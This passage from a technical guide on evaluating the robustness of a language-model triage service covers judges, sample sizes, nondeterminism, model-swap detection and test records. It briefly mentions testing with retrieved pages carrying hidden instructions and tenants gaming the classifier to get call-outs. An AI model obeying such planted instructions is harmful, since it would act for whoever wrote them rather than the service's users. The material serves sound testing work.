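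Task metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count how many words or phrases two texts share. DIN's *Evaluationsmethoden für die Genauigkeit von Systemen zur Verarbeitung natürlicher Sprache* (2026), the German edition of the ISO/IEC accuracy draft, lists both for generated text. Word overlap is a poor guide to whether short answers agree. For example, Hua and colleagues note that "fifty years" and "50 years" mean the same but have an overlap score of only 0.5 out of 1.

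The draft also lists BERTScore, which compares embeddings, and COMET, a model trained to rate translations. These can match synonyms, but embedding similarity is unreliable for negation, as the smoke alarm example showed. To choose a threshold for such a score, the company needs human judgements of some of its own replies.

People are the best check on all of these, though they don't always agree either. Hua and colleagues had three students judge 3,600 short answers with the correct answer in front of them. The table shows how closely the students agreed with each other and how closely their majority verdict agreed with the language-model judge. Both columns use versions of kappa.

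| Questions | Agreement among people | Agreement between people and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Questions about stories | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| All six benchmarks | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The judge did about as well as the people, but the task was easy. The students spent about six seconds on each answer, or about six hours each in total. Deciding whether two replies to a tenant give equally safe advice takes longer, and there is no correct reply to compare them with. The result for stories, where answers can take many forms, is probably the better guide to how well a judge would assess such replies.

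### Checking a language-model judge

*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that even if a judge makes a benchmark less sensitive to prompts, the judge is also sensitive to prompts, and testers need to measure this. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two judging prompts with the same meaning. Over 20 trials per question, GPT-4o-mini preferred the same answer under both prompts for 8 out of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini for 7 out of 10. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found a similar problem with many more cases. Changing the temperature of one judge moved its overall agreement with the reference verdicts by at most 0.6 points, while small changes to its instructions could move agreement by 1 to 5 points. The size of the effect depended on the judge and the model it was judging.

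Judges also have biases that better instructions may not remove:

- They may prefer text that they wrote themselves, so the judge should come from a different family of models than the service.
- They may reward length. In the experiment by Haase and colleagues, an automated scorer tended to rate longer ideas as more original, with a correlation of 0.35, though the ranking of the models held up after a correction for length.
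- They may favour the answer they see first. The tester can ask twice, with the order reversed, and send the pair to a person if the verdict changes.

Before using a judge, the company should have people compare a few hundred pairs of replies and check the judge's choices against theirs. It can also test the judge by making small changes to its instructions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) does this with typos, line breaks and synonyms. The paper treats a fully rewritten judging prompt as a new measuring instrument, which needs its own check. A company that edits the prompt halfway through a test therefore can't compare the results from before and after.

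Knowing the judge's error rates also makes it possible to correct the results. Suppose it wrongly reports a difference in 2% of pairs that agree and misses 10% of real differences. If $d$ is the true share of pairs that differ, the judge reports

$$0.02(1-d) + 0.9d = 0.02 + 0.88d.$$

The 6% and 9% from the repeat-run example then correspond to true shares of 4.5% and 8.0%. The excess rises from 3 points to 3.4 because subtracting the shares cancels out the false alarms but not the missed differences. This correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate in both comparisons. A judge that sees the misspelled message might report a difference because of the misspelling, so it should see only the replies and a correctly spelled description of the problem.

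### Conversations of several turns

In a conversation, tenants can vary the same request in new ways. One tenant describes the whole problem at once, while another writes "there's water", then "in the kitchen", then "near the sockets". A tenant may also correct an earlier statement ("sorry, I meant the bathroom") or mention a gas smell first and then spend five messages on parking. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists the structure of turns and the available tools as things later models may be sensitive to, but provides no measurements. Each variation needs an expected behaviour. In these examples, the service should give the same advice once it has the same facts, use the corrected room, and still take the gas smell into account.

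The tester can hold the earlier turns fixed and change only the latest message. This shows how the service handles a typo at that point, and the results are easy to compare. But it misses the typo's effects on later turns. For example, the service might normally respond to "There's water on the floor" by asking whether any sockets are nearby, but skip the question when the message contains a typo. The tenant may then never mention the sockets, and the later replies won't take them into account.

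Catching this requires running the whole conversation from the start. A fixed script doesn't work, because a scripted answer such as "Yes, right next to them" makes no sense if the service never asked the question. A person can play the tenant, or a language model can, using a list of facts that it reveals only when asked. The model's replies also vary at random, so the repeat runs have to include that variation.

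Small differences can also accumulate. If 6% of replies differ between identical runs at each of five turns, independently and with no later recovery, the share of conversations that differ somewhere is

$$1 - 0.94^5 \approx 27\%.$$

At 9% per turn it is 38%, so the excess grows from 3 points to 11. Real services may do better by asking again when something is unclear. It is therefore more useful to score the conversation's outcome, such as whether the right engineer gets the job, and how many turns it takes. A service that always reaches the right result but needs four extra questions when a tenant misspells "gas" still has a problem.

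### Retrieved documents

Many services search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt before the model writes its answer. The maintenance service might look up how to shut off the water in a particular building. If the tenant writes "stopcok", the search may not find the page about stopcocks, or it may find the right page but the model may misread the message.

If the supplier allows the company to choose which documents go into the prompt, the tester can separate the two by swapping them. Suppose the share of correct replies is:

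| | Documents found with the original message | Documents found with the misspelled message |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the original message | 90% | 82% |
| Model reads the misspelled message | 88% | 80% |

The misspellings lower the score by 10 points, 8 because of the search and 2 because of the model's reading. A search that tolerates spelling errors would therefore help, while replacing the model would make little difference. A customer who can only see the replies can't measure the two effects separately, but a list of the sources used for each reply would at least show whether the search found the right page.

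The tester should also perturb the documents. Changing their order, adding irrelevant pages or introducing scanning errors should not change the advice. Other changes should alter the reply. If the tester removes the only page about a building's stopcock, the service should say it doesn't have the information and refer the tenant to staff. If an old page contradicts a new one, the service should follow the new one, provided the dates are visible. Adding a page with hidden instructions to the model is a test of misuse, and the result belongs in a separate report.

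Documents can also change between runs. If someone updates the building manual after the original messages have run but before the misspelled ones, any change in the advice caused by the update will look like an effect of the typos. The tester should freeze the collection for the whole test, or at least alternate original and misspelled messages so that an update affects both about equally.

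## Setting the pass mark and the number of test inputs

A tester needs a pass mark for the robustness score and enough test messages to tell whether the service meets it. If a service handles 50 independent messages without a failure, its true failure rate could still be over 5%. Ten failures in 5,000 such messages are much better evidence of robustness, because the true rate is then unlikely to be above 0.4%.

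### The threshold procedure in the ISO/IEC draft

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires an organisation to set its threshold before the assessment and to base it on the task, the domain, the use case and its context, together with existing knowledge and good practice. The organisation also has to document its reasons. ISO/IEC apply thresholds to three kinds of measurement:

- A performance drop. For example, accuracy must fall by less than three points when messages contain typos.
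- A failure rate. For example, fewer than 1% of misspelled urgent messages may come back "not urgent".
- A violation probability. For example, a random typo in one particular message must have less than a 1% chance of changing its label. This is a local measure, so a good result for one message doesn't carry over to others.

The service counts as robust in that respect if the measurement is below the threshold. The draft sets no thresholds for the measures it uses only to compare models.

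The document also gives no numbers, which is reasonable because it covers every kind of neural network. More seriously, it compares measured drops and failure rates directly with the threshold and sets no minimum number of test inputs, so a lucky result on a small test would count as a pass.

### Where the number can come from

The cost of an error is the best starting point. Suppose the flat-letting company receives 20,000 messages a year, of which 5%, or 1,000, are urgent. An urgent message that waits until the next working day costs an average of £2,000 in extra damage and compensation. If the company can accept losses of £20,000 a year, it can afford ten missed messages:

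$$\frac{£20{,}000}{£2{,}000 \times 1{,}000} = 1\%.$$

The service must therefore miss fewer than 1% of urgent messages as they arrive, typos included. The pass mark for one kind of change depends on how common that change is. If 30% of urgent messages contain typos and the service misses 0.5% of the messages without typos, it could miss up to 2.2% of the messages with them and still meet the overall limit. But tenants who type badly would face over four times the risk of having an urgent message missed, so the company might prefer to apply the 1% limit to messages with typos too.

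A service could meet this mark by labelling every message "urgent", so the company also needs a limit on false alarms. If an unnecessary call-out costs £100, a false alarm rate of 2% on the other 19,000 messages would cost £38,000 a year. The balance between missed urgent messages and false alarms depends on the user's aims. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, gives the example of hiring. One employer may want to avoid missing strong candidates, while another wants to filter out weak ones.

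The company can also compare the service with the people who do the job now. Suppose an audit of 500 urgent messages finds that staff missed 15, or 3%. With a pass mark of 1%, the company would reject a service that misses 2% and leave the work to staff who miss more. It could reasonably use the staff's rate to decide whether to switch, and the 1% mark to decide whether the service can run without a human check. However, the staff's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8% to 4.9%, and according to the international guidance, baselines also need to be statistically robust. Staff should also read the same misspelled messages as the service.

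A regulator's figure would settle the minimum, but Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't give one. The best competing service's results show what is achievable, which helps the company choose a supplier, but they don't show what is safe. If the best service misses 4% of urgent messages, the company needs a human check whichever supplier it picks. The examples below use the 1% mark.

### Why a measured rate below the mark is not enough

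Suppose a service really misses 2% of urgent messages, twice the limit. In a test of 100 urgent messages, it has a 13% chance ($0.98^{100}$) of missing none and so passing under the draft's rule.

This matters because the company wants to know how well the service will handle next year's messages, not just the 100 in the test. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's summary, *New Report*, calls accuracy on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy needs wider margins of error because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically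 significant on the test set but not on the wider population.

The company needs the generalized figure, which it can get only if the test messages resemble a random sample of real ones. A formula can't correct for a test set that leaves out messages from tenants who write badly.

### How many messages a claim needs

The simplest case is a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the messages are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ messages is $(1-p)^n$. To support the claim that the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when $p$ is 1%:

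$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

The company therefore needs 299 urgent messages and no failures. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the failure rate, which gives 300 messages for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. (The 95% means that a service at or above the limit would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular service is good.)

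A test that allows no failures is also hard on good services. One that misses only 0.5% of urgent messages, half the limit, would pass just 22% of the time. Allowing a few failures in a larger test solves this:

| Failures allowed | Urgent messages needed | Chance that a service with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% |
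| 12 | About 1,950 | 81% |

Even in the largest of these tests, the measured rate can't be higher than about 0.6%. If 5% of messages are urgent, the company would have to read about 6,000 logged messages to find 299 urgent ones, and it would take almost two years to receive 1,950 urgent ones.

The tester has to choose a row of the table before starting. Suppose they plan for 299 messages, find one failure, and add another 174 in the hope of passing with one failure in 473. Allowing this second chance raises the risk of passing a service with a true failure rate of exactly 1% from 5% to about 7.6%.

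The usual formula for a margin of error doesn't work here. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error, which for right-or-wrong results is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the measured rate. The 95% interval is then the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With no failures, $p$ is zero and the margin of error disappears, whether the tester tried three messages or 3,000. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to this method for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and did worse with fewer.

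They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, another standard method for proportions, and consider the exact method (which gives the figure of 299) too cautious. That is good advice for reporting a score, but setting a pass mark calls for caution. Under the one-sided Wilson bound, a service could pass with no failures in 268 messages, and a service with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would then pass 6.8% of the time instead of 5%.

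### Many versions of the same message

If urgent messages are scarce, making ten misspelled versions of each provides more test inputs, but 2,000 results from 200 messages carry less information than 2,000 results from different messages. This is because a service that gets one version of a message wrong is likely to get others wrong too.

The loss depends on the correlation $\rho$ between results for the same message. It is 0 if failure on one version says nothing about the others, and 1 if all versions of a message pass or fail together. With $m$ versions per message, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

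$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

For ten versions of each message and a correlation of 0.5, this is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$. The 2,000 results therefore give as much information as about $2{,}000/5.5 \approx 364$ independent ones.

Real correlations can be higher. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested a small mathematics model on school problems made from templates, with different names and numbers in each variant. The correlation between variants of the same template was about 0.74, which would make the 2,000 results worth about 261 independent ones. The score on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to another when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when they all came from ten templates. A tester who ignored the templates would have reported the same margin of error in both cases, and with ten templates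 the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

This is a warning about messages generated from templates like "The {appliance} is {fault}". But sharing a source doesn't always matter so much. The correlation was only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project.

With enough source messages, the tester can calculate a clustered standard error, which accounts for the correlation between results from the same source. In Miller's analysis of a reading test with several questions per passage, it was three times the ordinary standard error. With only a few sources this method also fails, and Qiu had more success with a correlation estimated from earlier data. If the service passes everything, the tester needs earlier data to estimate the correlation, because there are no failures to check for grouping. Without such data, the safe choice is to count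 each source message once. No failures on 200 source messages would then support a failure rate below 1.5%, however many versions the tester made.

Repeated runs of the same message have the same limitation. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, answering each question twice reduces the variance of the score by a third. Asking twice as many questions once each would halve the variance with the same number of calls. Repeats make sense mainly when good messages are harder to obtain than API calls.

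### Comparing results on the same messages

Testers comparing two services, or one service before and after a change, should use the same messages for both. Suppose suppliers X and Y each label 1,000 messages. Only Y is right on 15, only X is right on 5, and on the other 980 both are right or both are wrong, so Y's accuracy is one percentage point higher. At around 90% accuracy, comparing only the two totals would give a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the gap would look like chance variation.

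McNemar's test uses only the 20 messages on which the services differ. If the services were equally accurate, each of these would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 15 or more going Y's way would be 2.1%. That is fairly strong evidence that Y is better. (This assumes the tester had a reason to expect Y to win. Otherwise the chance of a split this uneven in either direction is 4.1%.)

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used this test to check whether compressing a language model had reduced its accuracy. When they reran the original Llama 3.1 8B, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong, and moving it to other hardware or software switched up to 2.8%. The test correctly did not flag these changes. It did detect a drop of 0.79 points in a compressed version, which a rule that ignores drops of up to two points would have missed.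 A drop of 0.3 points that they highlight, in a compressed version of the larger Llama 3.3 70B, is less convincing. They ran three versions of the test and counted a detection if any one was significant at 5%, so the false alarm rate is guaranteed only to be at most 15%.

Fixed limits on accuracy loss have been criticised, but the ISO/IEC draft requires one. A fixed limit is used to check whether the loss is small enough to accept, while McNemar's test checks whether there is any loss at all. With 25,000 questions, McNemar's test can detect a loss too small to matter. With 50 it may miss a large one, so a supplier that reports "no significant drop" may have used too few questions to detect it.

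Non-inferiority testing puts the burden of proof on the service. The tester first sets a margin, the largest acceptable drop, and the service passes only if the upper confidence bound on its drop is below that margin. Take the two services from the scoring examples, which both fell from 90% to 85% accuracy when typos were added, and suppose the margin is seven points. If $b$ messages went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the standard error of the drop is

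$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong ($b$) | 50 | 130 |
| Wrong to right ($c$) | 0 | 80 |
| Measured drop | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Standard error | 0.69 points | 1.44 points |
| Upper bound (95%, one-sided) | 6.1 points | 7.4 points |
| Result | Pass | Not shown to be within the margin |

Both services would pass under the draft's rule because both measured drops are below seven points. Service 2 may well be within the margin too, but its results change so often in both directions that 1,000 messages are too few to show it.

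The number of messages needed therefore depends on how often results change. Suppose the margin is two points, the true drop is zero, and the company wants an 80% chance that the service passes. The company needs about 770 messages if 5% of results change and about 3,250 if 21% do. If the true drop is one point, only half the margin is left, and both figures roughly quadruple.

Miller's formula for detecting a difference between two models works in a similar way. With plausible but invented values in the formula, 969 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. That example leaves out random variation between runs. If that variation is included and the test has only 198 questions, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

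### A mark for each category or for the average

An average can hide the most dangerous failures. Suppose the service has these miss rates:

| Type of urgent message | Share of urgent messages | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plumbing | 60% | 0.5% |
| Heating | 30% | 0.5% |
| Electrical | 8% | 1% |
| Gas | 2% | 20% |

The average is 0.93%, below the 1% threshold, yet one gas leak in five waits until morning. With the separate threshold that the ISO/IEC draft sets for each part of the domain, the service would fail the test. The thresholds needn't be equal. If missing a gas leak is ten times as harmful as missing a burst pipe, the threshold for gas leaks should be about 0.1%.

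To support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the company needs 2,995 gas messages without a failure, but it receives only about 20 a year. A year's messages without a failure would support only a claim that the rate is below 14%. Staff can write more, but a few people writing hundreds of messages will repeat themselves, which brings back the clustering problem. The company would do better to send every message that mentions gas straight to the engineer and test that rule separately.

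Testing many categories also gives luck more chances. Whether the tester has to correct for this depends on the claim:

- If the service must pass in every category, the 5% limit on false passes needs no correction. A service that is unsafe in one category still has at most a 5% chance of passing there, and so at most a 5% chance of passing overall. But good services will fail more often. With an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent categories, a service has only an 11% chance of passing all ten, so each category needs a larger test.
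- If a supplier tests ten categories and advertises the ones it passed, a correction is essential. A service exactly at the limit in all ten would pass at least one by luck 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of categories. At 0.5% each, a claim of less than 1% failures takes 528 messages without a failure instead of 299.
- If the tester is looking for categories that have become worse, the same correction limits false alarms. Without it, 20 categories with no real change would produce at least one alarm 64% of the time.

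Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to look for damage across categories. Pooling all the results works best when the damage is widespread, and testing the largest standardised drop works best when only one category is affected. Fisher's method, a compromise between the two, tests each category separately and then combines the evidence. For the maintenance service, the largest drop matters most, because a fault confined to gas messages would barely affect the pooled result.

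The categories need to be set in advance. Otherwise, a supplier could merge gas with plumbing to hide the 20%, or split the messages so finely that no category has enough of them to show a problem. The draft requires organisations to justify how they divide the data, so that the categories don't skew the result.

### What adversarial results can support

An adversarial search selects altered messages because they cause errors, so its failures aren't a random sample of the messages tenants send. If a search changes the label of 300 out of 900 messages, this doesn't mean a third of real messages will fail. Adding those failures to failures from ordinary typos would produce a failure rate with no clear meaning.

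The tester can still calculate a margin of error if the 900 source messages are a random sample and the search is the same for each. For the attack success rate of 33%, the 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 36%. This is an estimate of how often the same search, with the same budget and permitted changes, would succeed on similar messages. The sample size is 900, however many calls the search made, because all the calls for one message test variations of the same text.

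The same reasoning applies if the search has no successes on 299 messages. That result would support the claim that this search succeeds on fewer than 1% of similar messages. A different search might still succeed on half of them, and running the first search on more messages, however many, would not rule that out.

A pass mark for adversarial results therefore has to specify the search, as in "fewer than 10% of messages broken by this search in 100 calls". Such a mark is useful for comparing suppliers or checking that an update hasn't made the service easier to fool. Basing the mark on costs is much harder, because they depend on how many people try to fool the service. Few tenants would want a flood labelled "not urgent", but many might want a dripping tap labelled "urgent" so that it is mended that night. At £100 per call-out, one successful trick costs little, but 500 tenants using it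 once a year would cost £50,000. The test can show that the trick works, but the company has to use its logs and its knowledge of its tenants to estimate how many would try it.

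## Making a result repeatable on a service that changes

The margins of error in the last section allow for luck in the choice of messages, but not for a service that changes after the test. Suppose the flat-letting company reports that typos change the label of 4% of messages. Someone can check this in three ways:

- Repeat the test, with the same messages and typos on the same version of the service. This shows how much of the result was chance.
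- Reproduce it in another laboratory, where a different team works from the written record. This also shows whether the record is complete.
- Look for the same conclusion with new messages and new typos. This shows whether the 4% says anything about messages outside the original test.

A result can pass the first two checks and fail the third. If a bug stops the typo program from altering words with capital letters, every repeat will give about 4%, even at a second laboratory that uses the same program.

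Researchers don't use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" consistently. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) measures repeatability by sending each prompt 30 times, but measures reproducibility by sending five variants of the prompt, which is closer to a rewording test. A report should therefore state what stayed the same between runs and what changed.

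### Why identical calls get different answers

The most obvious cause is sampling. A language model gives each possible next word a score $y_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{y_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature. Suppose the only options are "urgent", which scores 2, and "not urgent", which scores 1. The model answers "urgent" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 99.3% of the time at 0.2. At zero, the software picks the option with the highest score, so the answer should never vary.

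A service's output for the same input can still vary because the scores it is based on vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 0.1 + 100 rounds to 100, and subtracting 100 leaves 0. Subtracting 100 from 100 first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

Horace He and colleagues explained why the order changes in "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference", a September 2025 post in *Connectionism*, the research series of the AI company Thinking Machines. According to the passages that Willison (2025) quotes, the main cause is the load on the server, not processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as many people had thought. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, which varies in size with how busy the server is. The software divides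 up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the results slightly. These small differences can decide between two words with nearly equal scores, and that choice affects everything the model writes afterwards. A tenant's label can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment.

He's team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affects their results. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 runs of a small model then gave identical output, but the same work took about 61.5% longer. Later versions are faster, and *Detent* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, now both have a mode that does this. Only the supplier can switch it on. *LLM-42* (2026) suggests that the slowdown may be why suppliers have mostly kept it for debugging.

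Hardware has a similar effect. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports tests of models run without sampling on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, or about three of its 30 problems. Fixing the batch effect does not remove differences between types of processor.

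Some suppliers add hidden text to a customer's request. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that a hidden current date in the instructions can affect a model's output, and that the output stayed identical when the date was held fixed. The same request sent on different days may therefore give the model different inputs.

### How much the answers vary

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed (the number that starts a random generator), but accuracy still differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. On 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o never gave identical text for a question in all ten runs, and it chose the same answer every time on only 50. It was right at least once on 88 questions and right every time on 44.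 On a simple navigation task, it chose the same answer every time on 99.6% of questions. Models tended to be more stable when they wrote less, so a service that returns one label may be easier to test repeatably.

Newer models have the same problem. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment*, had current models judge whether documents about medical devices met a requirement. He sent 70 prompts to seven models five times a day on two days, using two routes to each model, such as OpenAI's own API and Microsoft's Azure. Labels changed between runs for 12 of the 14 combinations of model and route. The table shows some of the results from one day.

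| Model and route | Prompts whose label changed | Prompts whose cited passages changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure | 18 | 25 |

Eight of the 14 combinations rejected a temperature setting of zero, and the four from Google accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Asking for less reasoning made results less repeatable on seven of the eight combinations that allowed it. A one-day test can miss changes. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each day, but on one or two prompts, depending on the route, the label changed on the second day.

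Suzuki also served an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on his own hardware and sent it eight requests at a time. With the batch fix on, all 350 outputs were identical to those he got by sending requests one at a time. The output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts when the fix was off, and the label varied on five. Suzuki's company built the deterministic system he recommends, but this comparison changed only one setting, and others can easily check it. His prompts were at least 12,000 characters long, so results may vary less on a service that handles short repair requests.

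The company should send every message more than once, so that it can subtract the variation between runs from the effect of the typos. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, 2026) found that two or three runs were enough to estimate this variation on one set of programming problems. More runs added little precision, because most of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

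Suppliers also replace the model itself. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The June version seemed far worse at recognising prime numbers, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these results as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected to the paper's scoring. All 500 numbers in the first version of the paper were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither could do the task. In the programming test, the June version had added formatting marks around its code, and the researchers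 had counted this as a failure without checking whether the code was correct.

In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on equal numbers of primes and composites, and its accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that the March version was only guessing, because the two tests used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in a range, more than half of which are even and easy to spot, while Narayanan and Kapoor left out any with a factor below 30. When Chen and colleagues removed the formatting marks from GPT-4's programs, the share that passed their tests rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. GPT-4 had become better at these programming problems, but the formatting marks made it less useful to software that expected plain code.

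Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt, and they found no evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable. Their correction is fair, but a robustness test measures what the service does, including whether other software can read its replies.

GPT-3.5's accuracy on a medical exam fell by only 0.8 points between March and June, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues used a different task, an opinion survey, to measure how much answers vary without an update. Repeating the survey on the same version changed 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, while 27% changed between the two versions. Most of the change on the survey was therefore due to the update.

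Customers could at least choose between those two versions by name. A change is harder to notice when the name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5, repeated two months later under the same model name, in which the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Detecting a change of model

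*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a black-box test for whether the model behind an API has changed. The tester sends a set of prompts to a trusted source, such as the API on the day of the robustness test, and saves the replies. Later, the tester sends the same prompts to the API in use. If the model hasn't changed, an old reply and a new one should be about as similar as two old ones.

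To measure similarity, the tester counts the positions at which two replies have the same word or piece of a word. Suppose two old replies match at 60% of positions on average, two new ones at 58%, and an old and a new one at 50%. The distance between the two sets is

$$0.60 + 0.58 - 2 \times 0.50 = 0.18.$$

The tester then pools the old and new replies to each prompt, splits them at random and recalculates the distance, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance of 0.18 or more, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the old and new replies. This applies the same idea as subtracting the differences between identical runs, but to the whole text.

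With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test detected a typical alteration, such as storing the model's weights less precisely, about 77% of the time. It detected every swap to an unrelated model, but detected swaps between some Llama models only about three quarters of the time. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave different output from the weights Meta released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

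A monthly check at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Repeating the check with new replies after each alarm, and acting only if both checks find a change, cuts this to about 3%. The tester should also compare two samples known to come from the same version. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) checked resellers of language models twice, 11 to 18 days apart, but did not compare two official samples this way, so nobody knows how many of the changed verdicts were due to chance.

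The method works poorly on a service that returns only "urgent" or "not urgent", since one label carries little information. The tester should then use borderline messages, because almost any model will label a message about a flood correctly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that word probabilities, if the API returns them, can reveal a change as small as a single step of extra training. In that study, only 23% of the accessible endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned these probabilities.

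An overall comparison may miss a supplier that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) can expose this by looking for individual replies that would be strange for the claimed model. It also warns that honest suppliers alter their output through undocumented settings, so a difference does not prove cheating. A match does not prove honesty either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points out that a Model Equality Testing result covers only the samples tested. For the flat-letting company, an alarm is a reason to rerun the robustness test, because only that test can show whether typos now do more harm.

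### The test record

Another laboratory can reproduce the test only if the record contains everything that affects the result:

| Field | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Service version and date | Full model identifier, the route to it, and the time of every call |
| Settings | Prompt, temperature, seed, reasoning level and output limit, and whether the API accepted or ignored each one |
| Pre-processing | Version of the spelling corrector and spam filter, and the text that reached the model if the tester can see it |
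| Source inputs | Every message, where it came from, its correct label and who assigned it |
| Perturbation code and seeds | Program, version, all parameters and seeds, and every altered message |
| Query budget | The limit per message, the calls used, and the rule for failed or repeated calls |
| Rejected items | Every message removed, the reason, and whether software or people removed it |
| Raw outputs | The complete reply, before any software extracts the label |
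| Judge version | The judge's model, prompt, settings and marking criteria |

The first field needs more than a model's everyday name. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) lists its model identifiers, and "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001" includes a date, but "gpt-4o" doesn't specify a version. The route matters too, as Suzuki's results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show.

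The same paper is a good model for recording calls. Its main log has 4,310 rows, including four failed attempts and 16 duplicates of successful calls. A fixed rule of keeping the last success leaves the 4,290 results the researchers had planned. Without such a rule, a tester with two answers to the same message could keep the better one.

Saving the raw outputs lets someone else correct a scoring mistake without rerunning the test on a service that may have changed. The record should also include the judge, because it can vary as much as the service. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), 23 runs of the same 95 tasks gave scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because the judge wrote new marking criteria for each run. *ScienceArena* (2026) kept the answers fixed and had six judges mark each one three times. A judge's three marks agreed on 90% to 97% of items, depending on the judge.

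Real messages also contain names and addresses. If the company wants to publish the record, it should replace the names and addresses before the test, because replacing them afterwards would leave outsiders with different messages from the ones the service received.

### Two programs with the same name for a change

"Keyboard errors at 10%" is an incomplete description of a perturbation. For keyboard errors, Belinkov and Bisk replace one letter in every word, so "Water is coming through the kitchen ceiling" gets seven errors. MulTypo, set to 10%, makes only one error, which might be a missing or extra letter instead of a neighbouring key.

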